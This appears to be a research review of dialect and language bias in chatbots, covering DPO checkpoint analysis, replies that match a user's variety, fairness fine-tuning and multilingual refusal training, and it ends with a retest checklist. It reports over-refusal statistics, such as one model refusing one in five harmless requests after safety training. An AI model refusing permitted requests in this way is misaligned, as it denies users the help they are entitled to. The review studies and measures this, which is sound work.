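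The translated data provides a small test of the exposure explanation. GPT-3.5 rewrote about 75,000 of the comparisons in AAE, and the model kept its overall pattern after training on them. More exposure at this stage didn't remove the associations, although GPT-3.5's imitation of AAE may be a poor substitute for real AAE.

These results agree with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that covert stereotypes hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. They don't show that preference tuning can't change these stereotypes, because none of the data was designed to reduce dialect bias, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, not the whole model. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which was tuned much more heavily, had perhaps the weakest pattern of favourable and unfavourable traits, but it linked nearly all traits more with SAE.

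### How to read a training step

Kou and colleagues found a way to detect what a training stage favours, even when the model's replies don't show it. They used ten open model lineages whose developers had released a checkpoint, or saved version, after each stage of tuning. The lineages are four sizes of OLMo-2, two OLMo-3 models, two sizes of Tülu-2, Tülu-3-8B and Zephyr.

The method builds on how DPO works. During DPO, the developers keep a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. For any reply, they can compare the probability that the model now gives it with the probability that the frozen copy gives it. The log of this ratio, *R*, is positive if training has made the reply more likely. For each pair of answers, DPO minimises the loss

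loss = −ln σ(β[*R*(preferred) − *R*(rejected)])

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developers choose. The loss falls as *R* for the preferred answer rises above *R* for the rejected one, so *R* works like a reward.

Anyone with both checkpoints can calculate *R* for any reply, including one that was never in the training data. Kou and colleagues divide it by the length of the reply:

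*r*(*x*, *y*) = [ln *p*<sub>after</sub>(*y* | *x*) − ln *p*<sub>before</sub>(*y* | *x*)] / (number of tokens in *y*)

Here *x* is the request and *y* is the reply. For OLMo-2 and Tülu-3, this is the score DPO used in training, apart from the constant β. For lineages trained differently, it only describes how the probabilities changed.

For each request, the researchers took a standard reply from the fine-tuned model and converted it by rule into the user's variety. If the standard reply contains *your sister, who keeps dragging you*, the AAE version has *your sister, who keep dragging you*. The matching bonus measures whether training favours the AAE version more when the user writes in AAE:

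matching bonus = [*r*(AAE request, AAE reply) − *r*(AAE request, SAE reply)] − [*r*(SAE request, AAE reply) − *r*(SAE request, SAE reply)]

The following example uses invented log probabilities per token.

| Request | Reply | Before DPO | After DPO | Change (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | AAE | −1.40 | −1.43 | −0.03 |
| AAE | SAE | −1.10 | −1.05 | +0.05 |
| SAE | AAE | −1.50 | −1.51 | −0.01 |
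| SAE | SAE | −1.00 | −0.95 | +0.05 |

Training moved the AAE reply by −0.08 nats per token relative to the SAE reply when the request was in AAE, and by −0.06 when it was in SAE. The matching bonus is −0.08 − (−0.06) = −0.02 nats per token. Training made AAE replies less likely relative to SAE replies for both users, and the drop was slightly larger for the user who writes in AAE. Subtracting the second bracket removes any general shift against AAE replies, which would affect both users equally.

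The example also shows why such an effect may not be visible in a model's replies. Before DPO, the AAE reply was already 0.30 nats per token less likely than the SAE one, which makes it about ten trillion times less likely over 100 tokens. A change of a few hundredths of a nat in either direction would not make the model start replying in AAE.

### Standard replies and selective updates

The replies became more standard for every kind of informal user. These are the convergence ratios for British spelling, which measure how much of the user's variety the replies take on.

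| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.091 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.129 | 0.121 | 0.099 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.193 | 0.125 | 0.066 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.078 |

DPO lowered the ratio for British spelling in nine of the ten lineages, and the ratio for informal SAE in all ten. The ratio for AAE could not fall much because it was already low. It was only 0.022 when OLMo-2-7B's base model continued a user's text, and close to zero after fine-tuning. Formal users were the exception, because replies to them stayed formal. A last stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program can check, changed little.

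It is harder to say how much of the change came from fine-tuning, because base models need a different prompt format from chatbots, and the format affects how much a model copies. Of the six lineages tested with three prompt formats, only three showed a drop in British spelling during fine-tuning under every format.

The matching bonuses vary more than the replies do. The last column compares the average bonus for British and Australian English with the average for AAE and Singlish, after an adjustment described below.

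| DPO stage | Informal SAE | British | AAE | Singlish | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.007 | 0.004 | −0.009 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.004 | 0.002 | −0.018 | −0.007 | 0.027 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.013 | −0.002 | −0.021 | −0.015 | 0.012 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.071 | 0.012 |
| OLMo-3-7B | −0.028 | −0.014 | −0.026 | −0.025 | 0.018 |
| Tülu-3-8B | −0.007 | 0.009 | −0.018 | −0.023 | 0.027 |

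The adjusted difference is positive in all ten lineages and averages 0.020 nats per token, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.014 to 0.027. Kou and colleagues conclude that DPO favours matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish. This preference is relative, since the bonus for British English is often close to zero and the difference in most lineages comes mainly from the negative bonuses for AAE and Singlish.

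The adjustment accounts for each reply's length and how likely it was before DPO. It matters most for OLMo-2-32B, because DPO made unlikely replies of all kinds more likely in that model, and dialect replies are unlikely to begin with. Without the adjustment, the model's difference is −0.031, in favour of the stigmatised varieties. The unadjusted average for the ten lineages is 0.011, with an interval that starts at zero.

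The researchers also added this comparison after they had registered their plan. The registered analysis gives an average effect of only 0.006 (interval −0.030 to 0.041), but it was weak because it treated the four varieties as a sample from a larger set, and four are too few to generalise from. The selective update is therefore promising, but the test should be repeated with the adjusted comparison registered in advance.

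### Whether the update follows prestige

Preference tuning did not create the apparent preference for prestigious varieties. In OLMo-2-7B, British and Australian English already led the other four varieties in convergence before any tuning. The rank correlation between convergence and prestige was 0.778 at that stage and 0.845 after DPO.

Fine-tuning shows the same selectivity. In OLMo-2-7B, the unadjusted difference between the prestigious and stigmatised varieties was 0.032 for fine-tuning and 0.014 for DPO. Fine-tuning involves no choice between two answers, so raters' preferences can't be the only cause. Moreover, Ryan and colleagues report that GPT-4, rather than people, judged the preference data for Zephyr and Tülu-2-7B.

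The gap in convergence between prestigious and stigmatised varieties shrank during DPO, although Kou and colleagues had expected it to grow. In OLMo-2-7B, it fell from 0.230 to 0.141 during fine-tuning and then to 0.087 during DPO, because convergence started highest in replies to British and informal users and so could fall furthest there. The models also largely stopped matching both informal SAE and dialect, whereas Kou and colleagues had expected them to keep matching informal SAE and ignore only dialect.

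A prediction about the cause also failed. The researchers repeated DPO on OLMo-2-1B with extra pairs in which the preferred reply matched the user's AAE or Singlish. They expected convergence to rise steadily with the number of pairs, but adding 1,000 pairs, about the natural share of dialect in the data, made no difference, and neither did 5,000 or 20,000. Only 60,000 pairs, a third of the total, had a clear effect, and its size varied between runs. The few dialect prompts in ordinary preference data therefore probably have little influence on replies. They could still affect the matching bonus, which can change while replies stay the same. Kou and colleagues then designed pairs that match the user's variety more carefully.

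Informality explains part of the pattern in some models. OLMo-3-7B's bonus for informal SAE was as negative as its bonus for AAE, so it may have learned to avoid casual writing in general. In OLMo-2-7B, the bonus for AAE was more than four times as negative as the bonus for informal SAE, so informality alone doesn't explain the result.

The biggest problem with this test, as with the convergence ratios, is that it compares British and Australian spelling with AAE grammar. Singlish offers a partial check because the researchers represented it largely with added words such as *lah*. British spelling and Singlish particles both change words rather than grammar, yet they got opposite signs in seven of the ten lineages. This is evidence that grammar isn't the whole explanation, though adding a word is a bigger change than respelling one.

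A fairer comparison would use spelling on both sides. A tester could write replies that differ from SAE only in forms such as *runnin*, and compare their matching bonus with the one for *colour*. A second set could compare AAE grammar with grammar that is standard in Britain but unusual in America, such as *the team are playing well*. If the stigmatised form had the lower bonus in both sets, at similar starting probabilities, prestige would be a much more plausible explanation. The checkpoints are public, so these tests would not require training a new model.

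## Reducing the differences and testing again

A developer who finds that a chatbot serves dialect speakers worse has to decide what to fix. One possible aim is equal accuracy, so that AAE speakers get correct answers as often as SAE speakers do. A second is equal protection, where the refusal rate for harmful requests is the same in every variety, as is the rate for harmless requests. A third is replying in the user's own variety. If a chatbot solves maths problems equally well in AAE and SAE but always answers in SAE, it meets the first aim but not the third.

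Few people would object to equal accuracy or equal protection, as long as achieving them doesn't make the model worse. If a chatbot solves 90 per cent of problems in SAE and 85 per cent in AAE, a change that lowers both to 80 per cent closes the gap but makes the chatbot less accurate for speakers of both. People disagree much more about replies in a stigmatised variety.

### Which variety a chatbot should use

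*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 104 Black Americans about which dialect they wanted a system to use in seven situations, including help at work, customer service and text messages. Participants could choose a system that always uses SAE, always uses AAE, matches the user automatically or lets the user switch, or they could state no preference. The most popular choices were the system that always uses SAE and the one that lets the user switch. People preferred SAE for email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages. The sample came from an online panel and 81 of the 104 had attended college, so other AAE speakers may want something different.

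Replies in AAE call for caution partly because they may be caricatures. Sandoval and colleagues had 228 Black Americans judge continuations of interviews and tweets, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The models had been given two to five examples of real AAE. The scores for tweets run from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Writer of the continuation | Contains AAE features | Mocks how Black Americans speak |
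|---|---|---|
| Person | −0.57 | −0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | −0.57 |
| Mixtral | 0.66 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

The researchers conclude that the models' AAE was about as authentic as people's and generally not mocking. Llama's tweets are an exception, as they scored significantly higher for mocking than the human ones. The models also used more noticeable AAE than the people did, which could mean the models overdid it. The comparison is a little odd, since the judges didn't think the human tweets contained much AAE.

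Speakers may also use features that they don't want to hear from a chatbot. Oh and colleagues asked linguists which grammatical features a model should produce in their own varieties of English. The linguists rejected up to 90 per cent of the features in the eWAVE atlas, depending on the variety. Other native speakers then compared replies containing only the approved features with replies containing everything a user might write. Across six varieties, they preferred the replies with only approved features in 80.65 per cent of pairs and the fuller ones in 4.23 per cent. The first figure was 99 per cent for speakers of Irish English but only 53 per cent for speakers of Indian English. Both replies were in dialect, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have preferred a standard reply to either.

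The case for a standard default is that nearly everyone can read it, many people want it in formal settings, and it avoids caricature. Smith and colleagues object that always answering in SAE implies to a very large number of users that SAE is the correct way to write. They also see dangers in the alternatives. Imitating a dialect can stereotype its speakers, and it helps outsiders pose as members of a community, as the people behind Russian misinformation accounts did when they pretended to be Black. Blocking dialect altogether denies speakers a reply in their own variety. They conclude that popular models have no clear way to "win".

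Smith and colleagues therefore want to change who controls the technology. They point to Te Hiku Media, a Māori-owned organisation in New Zealand that collected over 300 hours of recordings from Māori speakers and used them to build speech recognition. They are less satisfied with a project in which 40 volunteers helped to train GPT-4 in Icelandic, because it is unclear whether Icelandic speakers share in the profits. Some communities may prefer not to provide data at all.

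Smith and colleagues are right that retraining a model doesn't change the social ranking. A hiring manager's opinion of AAE will stay the same, and a later model may learn the same ranking from new web text. But a biased hiring tool is still worth repairing in the meantime, and they recommend that developers test for harms to speakers of particular varieties. For replies, using the standard variety by default, with a working option to switch, comes closest to what the Black Americans in the survey asked for. Other communities would need to be asked separately.

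### Training for equal ratings

Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the gap between Llama-3.1-8B's ratings of AAE and SAE tweets with counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, which trains a model to give the same answer when only one attribute of the input changes. If the model had rated the SAE tweet in a pair 4 out of 5 for intelligence, they trained it to give both tweets a 4. They used 80 per cent of the 2,019 pairs for training and kept the rest for choosing settings and testing.

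The gap shrank for six of the twelve traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but when it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four and grew for eight. All the target scores came from tweets rated one at a time, which may be why the improvement didn't carry over. It is also unclear which traits improved, because the paper lists intelligence as a trait with reduced bias in one place and increased bias in another.

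An average gap can also hide differences within individual pairs. If the SAE tweet scores one point higher in one pair and one point lower in the next, the average gap is 0, even though the model scored the two tweets differently in both pairs. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also averaged the size of the differences, ignoring their direction, which gives 1 in this example. They report that differences within pairs persisted after fine-tuning.

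Equal scores are not always the right target. If two paired tweets differ in swearing as well as dialect, a model trained to rate them equally polite learns to ignore both differences. Developers can prevent this by removing such pairs before training.

A cheaper fix is to tell the model in the prompt to rate both dialects fairly. This reduced bias when the model rated the dialects side by side and, for several traits, when it rated each dialect separately. It sometimes worked better than fine-tuning. But the results depended on the wording of the instruction and varied between runs, so a company would have to test the exact prompt it planned to use.

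### Rewarding replies that match the user

Kou and colleagues tried to train a model to reply in the user's variety without exaggerating it. They used rules to convert the model's own standard reply into two dialect versions. The matched version had about as much dialect as the user's request (at most 1.25 times as much), and the exaggerated version had dialect features in every sentence. They then ran DPO with three kinds of pair, which together made up a third of the preference data.

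| User writes in | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Share of these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Matched | Standard | 50% |
| Dialect | Matched | Exaggerated | 25% |
| SAE | Standard | Exaggerated | 25% |

They trained OLMo-2-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on pairs in AAE and Singlish, and tested it on features that the pairs didn't contain. For comparison, they also used one-sided pairs, in which a dialect reply is preferred to a standard one. The table shows the change relative to a control model trained with extra standard replies.

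| Training data | Gain in convergence | Dialect features per 100 words, SAE users | The same, after a request for Standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds of pair | 0.173 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Without pairs against exaggeration | 0.583 | 0.04 | 7.36 |
| Without pairs for SAE users | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| One-sided pairs, original version | 0.043 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| One-sided pairs, same conversion method | 0.201 | 0.38 | 2.42 |

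The calibrated pairs increased convergence four times as much as the original one-sided pairs, but part of that advantage came from a better way of converting the replies. With the same conversion method, the one-sided pairs increased convergence slightly more, but the calibrated pairs prevented excessive dialect in the replies. Singlish replies contained 0.79 times as much dialect as the requests, compared with 10.41 times for the one-sided pairs, and replies to SAE users contained no detectable extra dialect. Convergence also rose by 0.150 in Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English, which were not in the training pairs.

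Removing the pairs for SAE users almost eliminated the gain, which is surprising because those pairs reward standard replies. Perhaps heavy dialect is then rejected only when the user writes in dialect, so the model learns to avoid dialect with those users. Kou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The researchers had set five criteria before seeing any results. The model met the ones for increased convergence and for following instructions in general. It failed the other three:

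- The amount of dialect in its replies was not closer overall to the user's than with one-sided pairs. Singlish improved, but AAE replies had only 0.17 times as much dialect as the requests, compared with 0.18 for one-sided pairs.
- It did not adjust properly when the researchers put more or less dialect into the same request.
- It still used some dialect when the user wrote "Please answer in Standard English."

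The last failure matters most if the aim is to give users a choice, because users need to be able to switch to SAE. The method also did little for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, where convergence rose by only 0.017, below the required 0.02 and far below the 0.154 from one-sided pairs.

Even perfect matching may be the wrong target, because the speakers in Oh and colleagues' experiment wanted less dialect from a chatbot than users might write. It would make sense to repeat the training with only the features that speakers approve of in replies.

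### Refusal training in more languages

If models refuse inconsistently because their safety training was mostly in English, safety training in more languages should help. But the data are hard to produce, because a language model asked to translate a harmful request may refuse. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoided this problem by using templates. They had a model replace the harmful words in a request with a label such as "illicit substance", translate the rest, and then fill the gap in the new language. Filling it with a harmful term produces a request that models should refuse, while a harmless term produces a similar request that they should answer. Other versions use names of local groups or events.

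The researchers expanded 2,000 English requests into 44 languages and trained several models on a mixture of refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, first by fine-tuning and then by DPO. They tested the models on 200 separate requests in up to 60 languages and averaged the results across the languages.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before | Harmful requests answered, after DPO | Harmless requests refused, before | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
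|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

All four models became safer. The two Apertus models also refused fewer harmless requests, but Olmo's refusals of them rose from about one in 37 to one in five. Some of Olmo's extra refusals may be justified. In a small check, safety experts who spoke the languages agreed that 91 per cent of the harmful requests were harmful but only 65 per cent of the "harmless" ones were harmless.

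Neuwinger and colleagues report that the models improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included. This suggests that safety training doesn't need to cover every language, which is encouraging for languages with few translators. However, the training weakened some of the models' other abilities. On a standard test of school mathematics, Llama's score fell from 84.0 to 68.5 per cent and Apertus-8B's from 63.3 to 51.4 per cent.

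A developer should compare both refusal rates in each language before and after this training, because a model can behave differently in English than in other languages. Before any of this training, the larger Olmo-3.1-32B answered none of the harmful test requests in English but 13.7 per cent of the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B answered more of them in English (13.0 per cent) than in translation (5.3 per cent).

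In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested how many languages the training needs. They built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests and refusals in 12 European languages, and used DPO to restore refusals in versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the internal direction associated with refusing. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the 12 languages.

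| Version | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Refusals removed | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| Retrained in English only | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Retrained in six high-resource languages | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Retrained in all except English | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Retrained in all 12 | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues write that training in all 12 languages gave the lowest rates for both models. Their figures support this only for the larger model. Of the four retrained versions of the smaller model, the one trained on all 12 languages did worst. The larger model's improvement may not come from the variety of languages alone, because the full dataset has 12 times as many examples as the English part. English-only training left the larger model with clear gaps between languages, and it answered 19.8 per cent of harmful requests in Slovenian but almost none in English.

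The smaller model's good result with English-only training is misleading, because the share of its replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40 per cent for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe, but it is poor service for someone who wrote in Czech. The larger model almost always replied in the user's language.

Every preferred answer in RefusEU is a refusal, so training on it could also teach a model to refuse harmless requests, which success rates for harmful requests don't measure. Even the languages in its low-resource group (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian) have a relatively large amount of text available, so the results provide little evidence about languages like Khmer or Yoruba.

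### Separate thresholds for each language

A company that uses a reward model to filter answers can set a separate cut-off score for each language instead of retraining the model. This helps when the model scores bad answers too high in some languages, as happened with Ukrainian. Correcting for each language's average score, as Zhou, Resck and colleagues did, assumes that answers are equally good on average in every language. That is reasonable for translations of the same answers, but a chatbot's ordinary answers may be worse in Ukrainian than in English. The correction would then hide the difference by leaving the Ukrainian scores too high relative to the English ones.

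A more reliable method is to have speakers of each language label answers as good or bad, then set each language's cut-off so that the same share of bad answers passes. In this invented example, the reward model scores Ukrainian answers too high and is worse at telling good ones from bad.

| | English | Ukrainian, English cut-off | Ukrainian, own cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers accepted | 10% | 39% | 10% |
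| Good answers accepted | 90% | 96% | 76% |

The separate cut-off gives Ukrainian speakers the same protection from bad answers, but they now lose 24 per cent of the good ones, compared with 10 per cent for English speakers. No cut-off can equalise both rates here. That would require a scorer that is better at telling good Ukrainian answers from bad ones. With the current scorer, the company has to decide which error is worse for its product.

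The labels are expensive too. With 200 bad answers in a language, a measured acceptance rate of 10 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Labelling 200 good and 200 bad answers in each of 23 languages takes 9,200 judgements, and the company would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the reward model.

Separate cut-offs are less practical for dialects because the system must first recognise the dialect. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to recognise nine varieties of English, and its accuracy on real text from six of them rose from 38.9 to 58.3 per cent. A filter that relied on it would still apply the wrong cut-off to about two texts in five.

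### A short retest

These repairs often improved the result the developers had trained for but left a related result unchanged or worse. A retest should therefore cover more than the original problem.

1. Before training, write down how much improvement would count as success and how much harm elsewhere would count as failure. Test the original model and the repaired one on the same items.
2. Include varieties, features and kinds of text that the training data left out. A model trained on tweets should also face emails or job applications.
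3. Cross dialect with formality. Harvey and colleagues found that the quality of a shopping chatbot's answers varied with the combination of the two, so an average over formal and casual messages could miss a problem that affects only casual AAE.
4. Have the model rate writers both alone and side by side, with each pair in both orders. Report the average gap and the average size of the differences between pairs.
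5. Send harmful and harmless requests in every variety, and have speakers check that each request is what its label claims. Record both refusal rates and the language of the reply.
6. If the model now replies in dialect, ask speakers whether the replies are natural or mocking, and check that it returns to the standard when a user asks.
7. Repeat a general test of reasoning and instruction following in each variety.
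8. Publish the before and after figures for every variety, with the number of items and the margin of error, so that an improvement in Singlish can't conceal a failure in AAE.
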